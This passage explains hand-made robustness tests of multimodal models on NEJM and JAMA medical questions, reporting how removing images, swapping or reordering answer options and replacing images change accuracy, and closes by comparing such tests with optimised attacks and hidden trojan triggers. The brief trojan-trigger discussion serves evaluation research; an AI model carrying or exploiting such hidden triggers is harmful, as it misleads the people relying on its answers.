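Outside researchers usually can't compute gradients for the largest commercial models, so they often test these models by changing the input by hand. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study of six models that accept both images and text. They used multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the skin.

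They first removed the images, then repeated this with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without images for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly throughout.

| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | Image needed, with | Image needed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
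| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

Most models' scores on JAMA hardly change when the images are removed, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can read medical images. On the questions that need an image, four of the models scored 34% to 38% without one, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o often refused to answer when the image was missing, so its score of 3.4% does not mean that it relied more on the image. Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may be the more appropriate response.

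To find out where the extra correct answers came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Replacing all four lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7% to 20%, and the other three models' scores to 20% or slightly below. The original wrong options had therefore helped the models pick the right one. The models may have seen the published questions during training, or learned what a typical set of options looks like. With images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

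The results from reordering the options are less clear. Gu and colleagues say that without images this lowered the accuracy of all the models, but o4-mini's accuracy did not change in their data. GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a net loss of 10 questions out of 175. With images it gained 8 questions. They attribute the loss to a reliance on the position of the answers, and say the gain is probably due to chance or to less distraction from the wrong options. Since the two changes are nearly the same size, chance should be considered as an explanation for the loss too. Repeating the test with many random orders would show how much scores vary by chance.

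In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see this as a sign that the models match images to familiar answers instead of interpreting them, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder. The figures also suggest that GPT-5 made some use of the images. If it had ignored them and kept its original answers, it could have been right only on questions it had previously got wrong, which were at most 16.7% of the total, so it must have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35%.

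More recent tests change the wording of a case. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Emotional content lowered GPT-5's score on one measure by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest drop among the four. In a test with contradictory information, GPT-5 was the only model to abandon correct judgements, which it did in 5 of 40 cases. All four models were equally good at recognising the most urgent problem, and their performance on this task was much more stable. Some models improved under emotional or distracting content. A weakness found in one model therefore can't be assumed in another, or in a later version of the same model.

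Tests that change the input by hand are easier to interpret than optimised attacks because the tester knows what changed. If reordering the options changes a model's answer, and repeated runs rule out chance, then the order affected the answer. After an optimised attack, someone still has to work out which part of the change mattered, which is why Casper and colleagues needed copy/paste tests. But changes made by hand can also have side effects. Removing an image takes away medical information, but it also leaves a question that refers to a missing picture, and GPT-4o refused to answer because the picture was missing, not because it lacked the medical information.

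Tests designed by hand also find less, because they cover only what the tester has thought of. Gu and colleagues reordered the options because they suspected position mattered. If a model had also learned to associate one hospital's tag with pneumonia, none of their tests would have singled it out. An optimised search could find the tag without anyone suspecting it, if the searcher could compute gradients or run a very large number of queries. A person would still have to recognise the tag in the result, and in the trojan benchmark people often failed to recognise a trigger even when choosing from a list of eight.
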